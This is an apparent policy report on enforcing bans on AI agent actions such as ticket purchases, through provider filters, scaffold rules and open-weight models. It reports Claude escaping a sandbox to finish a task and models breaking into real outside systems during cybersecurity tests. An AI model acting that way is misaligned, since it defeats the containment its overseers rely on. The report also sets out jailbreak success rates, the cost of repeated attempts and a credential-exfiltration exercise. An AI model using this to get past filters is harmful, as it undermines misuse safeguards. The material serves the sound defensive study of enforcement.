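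Besides running classifiers, the provider can block ticket sellers' addresses outright in tools that run on its own machines, such as web search or a hosted browser. It cannot do this for a browser on the operator's laptop. The provider also decides which other services to offer, such as fine-tuning. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that letting customers fine-tune a hosted model through an API may create weaknesses that are hard to fix.

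### What the filters stop and what they cost

Cunningham and colleagues paid outsiders to attack four versions of the system and try to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the table, a high-risk jailbreak is one that got answers to more than five of the eight questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Compute is shown relative to the first row.

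| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Real traffic refused | Computing cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The fall in cost is the clearest result. Sharma and colleagues reported that their original system added 23% to the cost of running the model and refused 0.38% of real traffic, which made it hard to use widely. If the first row has a similar overhead, the probe version adds less than 1%. A provider could afford to run that filter on all traffic, including traffic unrelated to weapons.

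The fall in jailbreaks is less certain. At the first row's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four high-risk jailbreaks on average, but would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The tests also involved different Claude models and bounty rules. The single jailbreak in the last row took 30 hours to find, and no one in that test got full answers to all eight questions.

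On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the best probe by itself let through roughly 1.4%. The rate would probably be higher against live attackers, who can adapt to a new defense. Experts working outside the bounty program broke the third system in the table on all the questions, using automated tools and a lot of effort. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

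The refusal rates are per request, so the share of an agent's tasks affected can be much higher. The rates also include any requests the filter was right to refuse, so the rate of wrongful refusals in the last row is at most 0.05%. An agent might send 30 requests to finish one task. If wrongful refusals came at random at that rate, about 1.5% of tasks would have at least one, compared with about 11% at the original 0.38%.

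### How long experts need to break a hosted model

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models before and after release, measures safeguards by how long an expert has to work to find a universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak works across a range of forbidden requests, so whoever finds one can keep using it until the provider fixes it. The institute has found one in every system it has tested.

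Safeguards on the best-defended subjects now take longer to break. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart. Breaking the earlier system's safeguards against biological misuse took 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the later system's took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. Two systems are too few to show a trend across the industry, and the institute found that some very recent models could still be broken with basic, widely known jailbreaks.

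More capable models have not been harder to break. The institute used results from a public contest to compare models' scores on a science exam with their resistance to attacks, and found almost no relationship (R² = 0.097, so capability accounts for about a tenth of the variation). It attributes the differences mainly to how much work each company puts into its defenses. This is encouraging for someone who wants a new ban enforced, because companies can choose to do that work, but enforcement won't improve on its own if they don't.

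Protection also varies within a single company's products. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team (which attacks models to test them), estimated that getting past the safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) also estimated that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

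Results from 2026 extend this to agents. The institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied, including tasks with several steps, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. According to the security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's documentation for the successor, GPT-5.6, the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, and these kept working through long agent tasks. OpenAI fixed the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

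The dollar cost of a jailbreak is easier to compare with a broker's profits than the hours it takes. In July 2026 the research organization FAR.AI tested how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were not jailbroken. At the hypothetical profit of $50 per ticket used earlier, a broker would recover $300 by selling six tickets. The GPT-5.6 result doesn't contradict the government testers' findings, because OpenAI had fixed the reported jailbreaks by then and the two groups used different attacks, but it does suggest that the fixes helped somewhat.

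The newest figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* of Gray Swan, a company that pays members of the public to attack AI models. In its contest of November 16 to 27, 2026, with 24 models, attackers succeeded on 0.3% of attempts against GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest to break, and on 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest. In separate tests by Gray Swan, the estimated chance of a break within one attempt was 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons with GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7% and 6.2% with Gemini 4 Neon. Even the lowest of these rates is hundreds of times higher than those Cunningham and colleagues report. Most of that gap probably comes from their stricter definition of a high-risk jailbreak, which had to work on at least six of eight questions.

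### From weapons to purchases

Almost all the strong results concern weapons because of companies' worries about their 2025 models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report* that several companies could not rule out that these models would help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with extra safeguards. None of the tests above measured a filter for purchases, account openings or posts.

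The UK AI Security Institute gives two explanations for why safeguards are weaker for some categories of request than for others. Companies often build an extra monitoring model for only one category. Categories with few legitimate uses are also easier to defend, because the provider can block broadly without annoying many people. This applies to requests for a nerve agent recipe, which hardly anyone has an innocent reason to make, but not to online purchases, which are one of the main reasons to have an agent.

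A low overall refusal rate can hide a high rate of wrongful refusals among requests close to the banned subject. Cunningham and colleagues noticed that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so its mistakes fell partly on people whose work is closest to the forbidden subject. Suppose that 1% of a provider's traffic concerns buying tickets, and that a filter enforcing a ban on buying concert tickets wrongly refuses 0.05% of all traffic. If all those mistakes affect people buying train and museum tickets, the filter refuses about 5% of the ticket requests it should allow.

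Jailbreaks can also make a model less capable, which gives weapons filters some help. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, but 49% and 32.3% when Cunningham and colleagues asked the questions through two different jailbreaks. Wrong chemistry is useless to someone making a weapon, but a broker just needs a form filled in, which a weakened model can probably do. Newer jailbreaks may not weaken the model this way, since those for GPT-5.6 appeared to leave its hacking skills intact.

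A purchase is in some ways easier to catch than a dangerous question. A weapons filter has to distinguish a vaccine researcher from a poisoner who uses the same words, but a ban on buying concert tickets applies to every customer, so enforcing it doesn't depend on intent. The text the filter checks will also usually name the concert, because the agent needs the seller's page to do its work. An operator who writes the scaffold controls what it sends to the provider, so this advantage is greatest with customers who aren't trying to hide anything.

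A provider that built a purchase filter could therefore probably stop most ordinary customers, with a tolerable number of wrongful refusals if the banned purchase is easy to recognize on the page. Until someone builds and tests such a filter, the ten minutes that Davies gives for other harmful content is a better guess than seven hours for how long a determined operator would need to get past it. Providers already filter for computer intrusion, however, and testers attacking those filters with agents have needed hours to get past them.

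### Repeated attempts and the price of an account

Blocking most attempts isn't enough if a customer can keep trying. As an illustration, suppose that 2% of attempts get past a filter and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%.

The same sum with the best and worst rates in Gray Swan's November contest gives 14% and 99.8%.

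Testers rely on repetition. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* reported that in an early study by the UK institute, models gave harmful responses in 90% to 100% of cases when researchers ran the same basic attacks five times. If the tries were independent, a 37% success rate per try would be enough to reach 90% over five tries. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the institute's staff sending one system thousands of automated prompts until it gave instructions for a lethal mixture, which it had at first refused to do.

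Closing accounts changes the sum. Suppose that each blocked attempt also leads the provider to close the account with probability 10%. An attempt then has three possible results. It succeeds (2%), it fails and costs the attacker the account (0.98 × 0.10 = 9.8%), or it fails and the attacker can try again (88.2%). The chance that an account succeeds before the provider closes it is

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10) ≈ 17%.

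The attacker needs an average of 5.9 accounts for one success, which comes to about $30 if each account costs $5. A broker who makes $200 on four tickets would pay that, and would stop only if accounts cost more than about $34 each.

The provider can make this more expensive in several ways, which work about equally well in this example. Halving the share of attempts that get through raises the average to 10.9 accounts, and doubling the chance of closure raises it to 10.8. Doubling the price of an account costs the attacker as much as needing 11.8 accounts at the old price. The price of new accounts therefore matters as much as the quality of the filter, and it may be easier to change.

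Real attempts aren't independent, which can help either the attacker or the provider. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak can use it for every later purchase, so they need the 5.9 accounts only once, and the ban stops working until the provider notices. But the average attacker is much worse than the best ones. Gray Swan reports 5.7 million attempts by 4,508 people, with a success rate of 2.8%, yet only 1,179 of those people ever broke a model. Either most of the others gave up after a few messages or success depends heavily on who is trying.

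Automatic closure also harms some honest customers. If 0.05% of their requests are wrongly refused and each refusal has a 10% chance of closing the account, a customer whose agent sends 1,000 requests has about a 5% chance of losing the account. Agents can send that many requests in a few days. A provider would have to use a more lenient rule or consider more than one refusal before acting.

### Watching an account over time

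A provider can use an account's history to detect banned activity that isn't visible in a single request. One ticket purchase looks ordinary, but forty in an hour under forty names suggest a broker, even if every request passed the filter. The provider can then ask for an explanation, slow the account down or close it.

Anthropic has published several collections of cases of customers misusing its models. The latest, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The customers included suspected state-sponsored groups, sellers of commercial spyware, and criminals such as the operators of a network of fake dating apps built to defraud users.

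A group that Anthropic links to the Russian state and calls GTG-20006 used Claude to run much of an espionage campaign. The Pioneer's *Anthropic foils AI misuse for cyber, bio threats* (2026) describes automated workflows that researched and registered web domains, set up hosting for them, sent phishing emails and then watched for victims whose computers had been compromised. Thousands of honest businesses register domains every day, so banning registration would be unreasonable. A filter that checked only that step could not detect the attack, because the registration is malicious only in combination with the steps before and after it.

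Anthropic traced more than 20 organizations that the group had targeted in its planning, reconnaissance or live operations, including government ministries and embassies. Monitoring ended the group's use of Claude for this campaign, but only after some of the work was done. Such a delay matters less for a ban on spam than for a ban on ticket buying by brokers. Closing a spammer's account after a day still prevents the next month of spam, but a broker may need only the first ten minutes of a ticket sale.

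These cases can't show what share of misuse Anthropic catches, because the company chose notable ones and nobody can count the operations it missed. Anthropic also says that none of them involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, except for one case of illicit distillation (copying a model by training another on its answers). Better safeguards on those models may be part of the reason, but the models had also been available for less time and to fewer people.

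### Checking who the customer is

Identity checks make it harder for a customer whose account the provider has closed to open a new one. The customer can return within minutes if an account requires only an email address and a payment card, but will need somebody else's documents if it requires a passport or a company registration.

Banks already work under know-your-customer rules, and Egan and Heim have proposed applying them to companies that rent out computing power for training AI. Ansari points out that requests to a finished model are harder to cover than training. Training a large model is a long, expensive job run by a customer who is easy to identify, whereas an API handles huge numbers of small requests, many of them generated by other programs.

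A person who wants an agent to buy tickets often reaches the provider through another company, such as one that sells a shopping assistant to a million people. The provider can verify that company, but only the company knows its users, so a banned user's requests look to the provider like a small part of a respectable account's traffic. A provider could require such companies to check their own users and attach a stable code to each user's requests. It could then act against one user without learning the person's name, provided the company does both honestly.

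A provider can restrict its riskiest models to customers it has chosen. The Decoder noted that Anthropic limited Claude Mythos to a small group, while OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public. Restricting access works when few people have a good reason to use the model. It isn't realistic for the everyday models behind shopping agents, because a lengthy identity check would drive away many honest customers.

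Agents may also make identity checks easier to pass. The UK institute tests whether models could copy themselves to other computers without help, and some of its tasks involve passing the checks that financial services require or buying computing power from a cloud company. On 11 of these tests, success rose from under 5% for the best model of early 2023 to over 60% for two models by summer 2025. The tasks are simplified, and the overall figure doesn't give the success rate for identity checks alone. Still, a provider that relies on paperwork to keep out banned customers should expect them to use agents to complete it.

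### What happens out of the provider's sight

The provider never observes the sale itself. If the scaffold sends no screenshot after the last click, the provider can't tell a completed purchase from a declined card, so a limit of four tickets per customer enforced at the API would count attempted purchases rather than tickets bought. An honest buyer whose card was declined twice might reach the limit without getting any tickets.

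A provider also can't follow a task that continues elsewhere. One person can hold several accounts, and one agent can use models from several companies, often for innocent reasons such as price. If each account or company handles only part of a banned task, each part may look permitted. A provider can link some of its own accounts through shared payment cards, phone numbers or network addresses, but to track activity across companies it depends on others sharing what they know. Anthropic shares intelligence about the operations it finds with authorities and industry partners where it considers this appropriate. This kind of sharing is better suited to espionage than to small cases such as one person buying six concert tickets.

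Closer monitoring would reduce these gaps but also reduce privacy. Ansari cites work by Bernabei and colleagues on the privacy obstacles to supervising computing, and argues that these obstacles are more serious when supervising the use of finished models than when supervising training, because the provider has to examine what individual people ask. An agent's screenshots can contain bank balances, medical appointments and other people's messages. Most customers would accept some checking to prevent a biological attack, but keeping and cross-referencing the same material to enforce a limit on concert ticket purchases is much harder to justify.

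### Holding back the model

A provider can also withhold a model entirely. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer builds and how the developer tests them. Eadicicco (2026) describes the aim in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* as ensuring that safety and security measures keep pace with development.

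The same essay describes a separate delay to training. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). This delay affects when a stronger model will exist, whereas the release pause affects who can use one that Anthropic has already trained.

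If a provider doesn't offer a model through a public API, the public can't get banned requests past its filters, and the provider doesn't need to check the public's accounts. Withholding a model is the most reliable control a provider has, but also the least specific, because it denies customers every use in order to prevent a few. Anthropic's decision to withhold its next models from general release is also evidence about filters, because the company has published some of the strongest results on stopping jailbreaks and still judged its own filters inadequate.

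The UK institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders can prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. A release pause can lengthen that period only for abilities that older models lack, and older models can already buy tickets. The length also depends on how far behind competitors are, and Amodei writes that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

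## Bans enforced in the agent scaffold

A ban in the scaffold works with any model, including an old or open-weight one that can already buy tickets. The scaffold carries out the model's tool calls, so it can check each call first and block forbidden ones. It can also apply exact limits, such as $90 per ticket, which training can't guarantee. But the operator controls the scaffold and can remove the check.

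### Checking a tool call before it runs

*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) treats each of the model's tool calls as a proposal that the host application can authorize or reject before anything runs. After a rejection, the scaffold usually returns an error message, and the model can try another way to finish the task.

The simplest check is a tool allowlist, which names the tools the agent may use. An agent whose only tools are a calendar and a search engine can't buy anything. If the agent needs a tool for some purposes but not others, the operator can add rules that restrict the tool's arguments, the values the model fills in. Brooker's *Agent Safety is a Box* gives a policy of a few lines that lets a customer service agent issue a refund only if the amount is under 500. Brooker works on such controls at Amazon Web Services, which sells them.

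The general form of the check is a function:

decision(tool, arguments, state, policy) → allow, ask or deny.

The state is the information the scaffold has recorded about the session so far, such as which page is open and which purchases the user has approved. "Ask" pauses the agent until a person answers. When several rules apply to one call, *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) gives precedence to the most restrictive verdict. A user's approval therefore satisfies an "ask", which is a permission prompt, but can't lift a "deny", which is a ban.

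Ordinary code compares each tool call with the rule and takes no instructions from the model. Jailbreaks and hostile web pages work by changing what the model writes, so they don't change the rule. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) takes the facts for this comparison only from tool results and the user's own messages, so if the model writes that the user has approved a transfer, that has no effect on the check.

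In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code, the company's programming agent, a prompt with a malicious step among ordinary instructions. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude sent secret credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, so the defenses in the model had nothing unusual to detect. A network rule would have blocked the upload no matter who asked for it.

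### A policy for the ticket ban

Since the same click can buy a ticket or a book, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *ceLLMate*, apply the rules to web requests instead. The request that completes a purchase has the same meaning whatever the agent clicked or typed to send it. One of their rules, which is close to a ticket ban, lets the agent check out on Amazon only if the total is under $50. Their Chrome extension, which enforces the rules, blocked the attacks in the WASP benchmark and added 7.25% to 15% to response times. It needs a list of what each request on a site does, which they hope websites will publish.

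With such a list, an operator could write the ticket ban in four rules.

| When the agent is about to | Verdict |
| --- | --- |
| Use any tool other than the browser | Deny |
| Pay a listed ticket seller | Deny, unless the order shows an event type other than "concert" |
| Make any other payment | Ask, showing the seller, the item and the total |
| Do anything else | Allow |

The agent can look up Friday's concert and compare prices. If it tries to pay for a seat, the scaffold blocks the request, even if the user has approved it. A request to buy a museum ticket from the same seller goes to the user for confirmation.

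A rule that denied payment only if the event type was "concert" would allow any order where the seller left that field blank. Yu and colleagues prefer rules that block an action until a condition holds, because a missing fact then leads to a block. Such rules also block a museum ticket whose event type is blank. The policy above can also miss a concert hall that sells its own tickets. If the hall isn't on the list of sellers, the scaffold only prompts the user to confirm, and a user who wants the tickets will do so.

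An approval should also cover only one payment. In the system Yu and colleagues built, each approval expires once the agent uses it, so an agent that retries a failed payment has to ask again.

Turning a written policy into working rules is harder than this example suggests. Yu and colleagues had a language model extract rules from an airline's customer service policy, and 37% of the 79 candidate rules could not work as written. In a set of rules for a shop, "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the tools for logging in. A rule for a telecom company denied payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time anyone should send one. When the researchers replayed old sessions with this rule in place, it refused 47 of 49 legitimate requests. Automatic checks caught the login rule before it ran, and the replay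 caught the billing rule.

### Other routes to the same purchase

The ticket policy denies every tool except the browser because an agent can often do the same thing in several ways. It might buy a ticket by clicking on a page, running a command, calling the seller's API or writing a script, and blocking one of these routes leaves the others open. Meng and colleagues blocked the tool that sends a browser agent straight to a given address, but the agent still reached the forbidden site with its remaining tools.

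*Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists every route to an action and checks that each one passes through the same control. The test setup has 12 kinds of action and five kinds of interface, which makes 60 routes. An approval for one route isn't valid on another, because a command may have different default settings from the button that does the same job. The method guarantees nothing about unlisted routes, and an agent that can write its own programs can create new ones.

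An agent scaffold can easily block every call to a dangerous tool, but this may do little to prevent harm. In *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, Sidik and Rokach (2026) banned the command-line tool in 500 automated tasks, and their system stopped all 70 attempts to use it. They also tested the system on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the emails, files and web pages an agent reads. Attacks succeeded 90.3% of the time without the system and 88.9% with it, because they could cause harm using only permitted tools.

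A sandbox blocks many routes by limiting what the agent's programs can reach. For example, it can let them write only to one folder and connect only to approved servers. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why both limits are necessary. Without the network limit, an agent can send out private files, and without the file limit, it can escape the sandbox and regain network access. In Brooker's design, the agent can send data only to a gateway that applies the policy, so a script the agent writes must pass the same check as an ordinary tool call.

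Network limits usually apply to whole domains, which is too coarse for the ticket ban. An agent that may read concert dates on a seller's site can also reach its checkout, so enforcing the ban requires inspecting individual requests. Anthropic had the same problem with Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. The sandbox had to allow connections to Anthropic's own API, and an outsider showed that a malicious file could use that connection to send the user's files to an attacker's account. Anthropic now inspects the requests and accepts only those that carry the session's own key.

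### Bans on a sequence of steps

Some bans apply to a combination of actions that are each permitted. Under a ban on ticket resale, for example, an agent may buy a ticket and may list things for sale, but may not list the ticket it has just bought. An allowlist can't express this rule, so *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* decides whether to allow an action based on all the agent's previous steps as well as the action itself.

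*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system that records each message, tool call and result in a session as a node in a graph, linked to the earlier items that may have influenced it. One rule blocks an email to an outsider only if its links lead back to both an untrusted document and a secret file. A resale rule could similarly block a listing whose links lead back to a ticket purchase.

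The people writing the rules still have to anticipate each forbidden combination of steps. *Bounded Agents* (2026) simulated a fully hijacked model by inserting the attacker's tool call directly into the session. Of 609 attacks, 18 succeeded despite the policy, four of them because no rule covered the pair of steps involved. If a sequence spans two sessions or two agents, the scaffold also needs a shared record of both. Without one, it would miss an agent that buys tickets in one session and lists them for sale in another.

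### Security gained and tasks lost

Several groups have measured policy systems on AgentDojo. The NOMOS and Progent rows come from the same experiment, which ran one small open-weight model on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The FORGE row comes from tests with different models and tasks.

| System | Attacks that succeed, without → with | Harmless tasks completed, without → with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FORGE (rules on the session's history) | 14.1% → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% |
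| NOMOS (fixed rules from a written policy) | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Progent (a model writes rules for each task) | 46.5% → 5.6% | 79.2% → 62.5% |

All three systems stop most attacks but make harmless tasks fail more often. FORGE links an action to anything that might have influenced it, so it sometimes blocks harmless actions. Progent's failures came from vague requests. When a user asks to pay a bill "like last month", the request doesn't name the account, so rules based on the request can't tell the right account from the attacker's. NOMOS allows payments only to accounts that the user named or has paid before, which stopped the attacks but also blocked the payment of a genuine bill from a new payee.

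The comparison is somewhat unfair to Progent. Yu and colleagues designed NOMOS, and they could run only the version of Progent in which a model writes the rules. Progent's developers reported that, across all of AgentDojo, 1.0% of attacks succeeded and task completion fell by three points. There were also only 16 banking tasks, so the gap between NOMOS and Progent in harmless tasks could be due to chance.

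NOMOS did much worse on AgentDojo's tasks for Slack, a workplace chat service. Correcting one rule cut successful attacks from 15 of 105 to none, but the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. Many of those tasks require the agent to act on names and addresses it finds while reading, which the rule forbids.

A simple allowlist can improve security with little loss of usefulness when it fits the task. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) reports on a filter in which a model reads the user's request and picks the necessary tools before the agent starts. With the filter, attacks succeeded 6.5% of the time. The agent completed 69.7% of harmless tasks, compared with 67.1% with no defense, so the filter did not measurably reduce task completion. Sidik and Rokach's system assigned tools by six broad types of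 task, which may be why it was much less effective on the same benchmark.

Capability-specific bans restrict what a user may have an agent do, so τ²-bench tests them more closely than AgentDojo, which measures hijacking by outsiders. In τ²-bench, an agent handles customers' requests under a company's rules, such as a ban on changing the cheapest tickets. The model Yu and colleagues used had the airline's rules in its prompt, yet 66.3% of the changes it made to bookings broke them. With the check in the scaffold, the figure fell to 2.6%, and in the retail version it fell from 30.8% to 6.9%.

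The agents also finished more of their tasks, probably because the error message named the broken rule, so the model could look for a permitted solution. Palumbo and colleagues found the same with stronger models, whose success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and slightly on the retail ones. These figures are the most encouraging for an operator who wants to obey a ban on purchases, but they apply to agents with clearly labelled tools, such as one for changing a booking. An agent that clicks through websites is harder to check, and neither group tested one on these tasks.

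### Asking a person

A policy can send doubtful cases to a person, but people soon stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

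The testers were working on a project that wasn't their own, so they may have been less careful than usual. But many users of the real product avoid approval prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with approvals switched off, and nearly half of Claude Code's command-line users have written rules that approve some commands in advance. Most of those rules are broad enough to permit almost anything.

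Anthropic now has a classifier review each action by default. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study. Anthropic ran the comparison on its own product, but the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for safety, designed attacks to get past the classifier, which still missed 7% of them after Anthropic made improvements. Like a classifier at the API, one in the scaffold makes mistakes that an attacker can look for, so an exact rule is better for a ban wherever someone can write one.

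Asking less often also helps. Putting Claude Code in a sandbox let Anthropic drop 84% of the permission prompts, because most actions inside the sandbox could do little harm. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests to take a single action, so they do pay attention to some questions. The ticket policy above asks only before a payment and shows the price, which should get more attention than a stream of technical commands, although none of these studies tested this.

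### What commercial browser agents block

Companies that sell browser agents have built similar bans into their products. eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* reports that Anthropic blocked financial services and pirated content during the pilot of Claude for Chrome, and made users confirm purchases. Anthropic seems to have loosened the block on financial sites since then. In November 2026, its *Use Claude in Chrome safely* listed adult sites and known piracy sites as blocked, but said Claude asks permission before opening a financial site. Another Anthropic help page, from September, still listed banks, investment platforms and cryptocurrency exchanges among the sites blocked by default.

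Anthropic's documents are also inconsistent about purchases. The *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* stated in late August that Claude may not make purchases or create accounts, whatever permissions the user gives. The product page, *Claude in Chrome*, said in the same month that purchases would "wait for you", which suggests that the user can approve them. The November safety page still lists stock trading as a prohibited action but doesn't list purchases, and it says users are responsible for any purchases Claude makes. A regulator would have to test Claude in Chrome to find out whether it will make a purchase.

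In May 2025 OpenAI described training the model behind its Operator agent to refuse banking transactions and to ask before submitting a purchase. Users also had to watch the agent while it worked on sensitive sites such as email. ChatGPT agent kept the block on bank transfers when it launched in July 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches powerful ChatGPT agent that automates complex tasks*.

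The newer products keep the confirmations. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* (July 2026) describes a confirmation before any action that is hard to undo or creates a financial or legal commitment. In September 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* still mentioned refusals of "disallowed tasks" and supervision on certain sites, but that wording is too general to show whether bank transfers are still blocked.

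A company can block listed sites more reliably than it can block purchases. To block a site, the scaffold compares its address with a list. The list will always miss some sites, and Anthropic asks users to report omissions. To block purchases everywhere, a model or an automatic check has to recognize a purchase on a page it may never have encountered. OpenAI trained its model to do this, and Anthropic also runs an automatic check that can use the latest screenshot. A ban on purchases in these products is therefore prone to some of the same errors as training and filters, even when a help page presents it as absolute.

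### Who can change the rules

Whoever runs the scaffold can edit it. A broker running an agent on a laptop needs only a minute to delete the rule against buying concert tickets, or can replace the scaffold with a freely available one such as OpenClaw. The one-time cost *F* of getting around the ban and the extra cost *c* per ticket are both close to zero, so the broker profits from the first ticket onward.

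The systems described above were not designed to stop such a person. Palumbo and colleagues assume that the policy expresses what the user wants and that nobody tampers with the software enforcing it. Zhu and Wang assume an attacker who fully controls the agent but not the components that check its actions. Both systems protect an honest operator from a misbehaving model or a hostile web page.

Customers can't edit a scaffold that runs on the company's servers, so a ban in a hosted product binds everyone who uses it. But a customer who wants to make a forbidden purchase can use another agent. Employers can impose similar bans on their staff. For example, administrators of Claude in Chrome can restrict it to approved sites, and employees can't override the restriction.

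For companies that want to comply, the scaffold is still the best layer for most bans on actions. The rules can be exact, they work with any model, and the company can change them in an afternoon. For companies that also want to prove they complied, Kaul and colleagues propose a signed receipt for every action, recording which version of the policy allowed it, so that an auditor can repeat the decision later. Receipts cover only the actions that went through the check, so an auditor can't use them to detect a second agent that the company runs without the check.

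Operators who want to enforce a ban can still make mistakes. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code that let a downloaded project run its own code before the user had agreed to trust it. Anthropic found that the standard security software in its products held up well, while the parts it had written itself failed. Models can also get past restrictions, as Claude did at Anthropic when it escaped a sandbox to finish a task.

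The most serious failures became public in the summer of 2026. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. All three companies wanted to keep their models contained, and they have far more security expertise than most businesses that will run shopping agents.

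## Agents built from open-weight models and public scaffolds

An operator who downloads an open-weight model and runs it in a free scaffold has no provider and can change every rule in the weights and the software. Of the four layers, only the receiving platform is still outside the operator's control. AI companies' bans can restrain such an operator only while downloadable models are too weak for the job, or if whoever supplies the model or the computers refuses to provide them.

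### The parts and what they cost

The model is a set of files that developers publish for download on a site such as Hugging Face. The scaffold is free software. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, mentions OpenClaw, an open-source agent that browses the web, manages files, runs code and operates desktop programs. The operator also needs software that lets the scaffold control a browser, which is free too, and a computer that can run the model.

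OpenClaw also works with hosted models, whose providers check users' requests, but nobody checks requests to a downloaded model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* acknowledges that the developer can't monitor copies of the model, notice patterns of abuse or trace misuse to its source. A developer can publish filters alongside the weights, but Casper and colleagues point out that anyone running the model can easily switch them off. Further training also removes the refusals trained into the model.

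The rules in a public scaffold can be weak even before anyone edits them. *OpenGCUA* (2026), a free scaffold for controlling a desktop computer, has a system prompt that tells the model to ask the user before a purchase or a deletion, but no code enforces this rule. The developers advise running the scaffold only on a computer whose contents the owner can do without.

The cost of hardware depends on the size of the model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, 2026). At one byte per parameter, a common format for running models, the weights alone take up about 3,000 gigabytes of memory, which requires a rack of data-center chips. An operator can rent these chips in the cloud. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation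 (CAISI) downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face and ran them on cloud servers. A model with 27 billion parameters needs about 27 gigabytes, which fits on a single top-end consumer graphics card.

### How well open-weight agents use a computer

Tasks in the older OSWorld benchmark take a person about two minutes. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that by September 2026 open-weight models scored above 80% on it and the best Claude Opus model scored 83.4%. The paper introduces a harder test of 305 tasks. The average task uses three or four programs and has about nine subgoals, each of which depends on the one before. All the models ran in public scaffolds from the OSWorld project. A judge model assessed which subgoals they had completed and agreed with human annotators 94.1% of the time.

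The last column of the table divides the token cost by the completion rate.

| Model | Weights | Tasks completed | Token cost per task | Token cost per completed task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 77.7% | $5.60 | $7.21 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Closed | 74.4% | $0.51 | $0.69 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | Open, 125 billion parameters | 55.1% | $0.20 | $0.36 |
| Kimi K3 | Open, 2.8 trillion | 39.3% | $5.51 | $14.02 |
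| Qwen 3.8 27B | Open, 27 billion | 32.1% | $0.15 | $0.47 |
| MiniMax M3 | Open, 428 billion | 28.9% | $1.04 | $3.60 |

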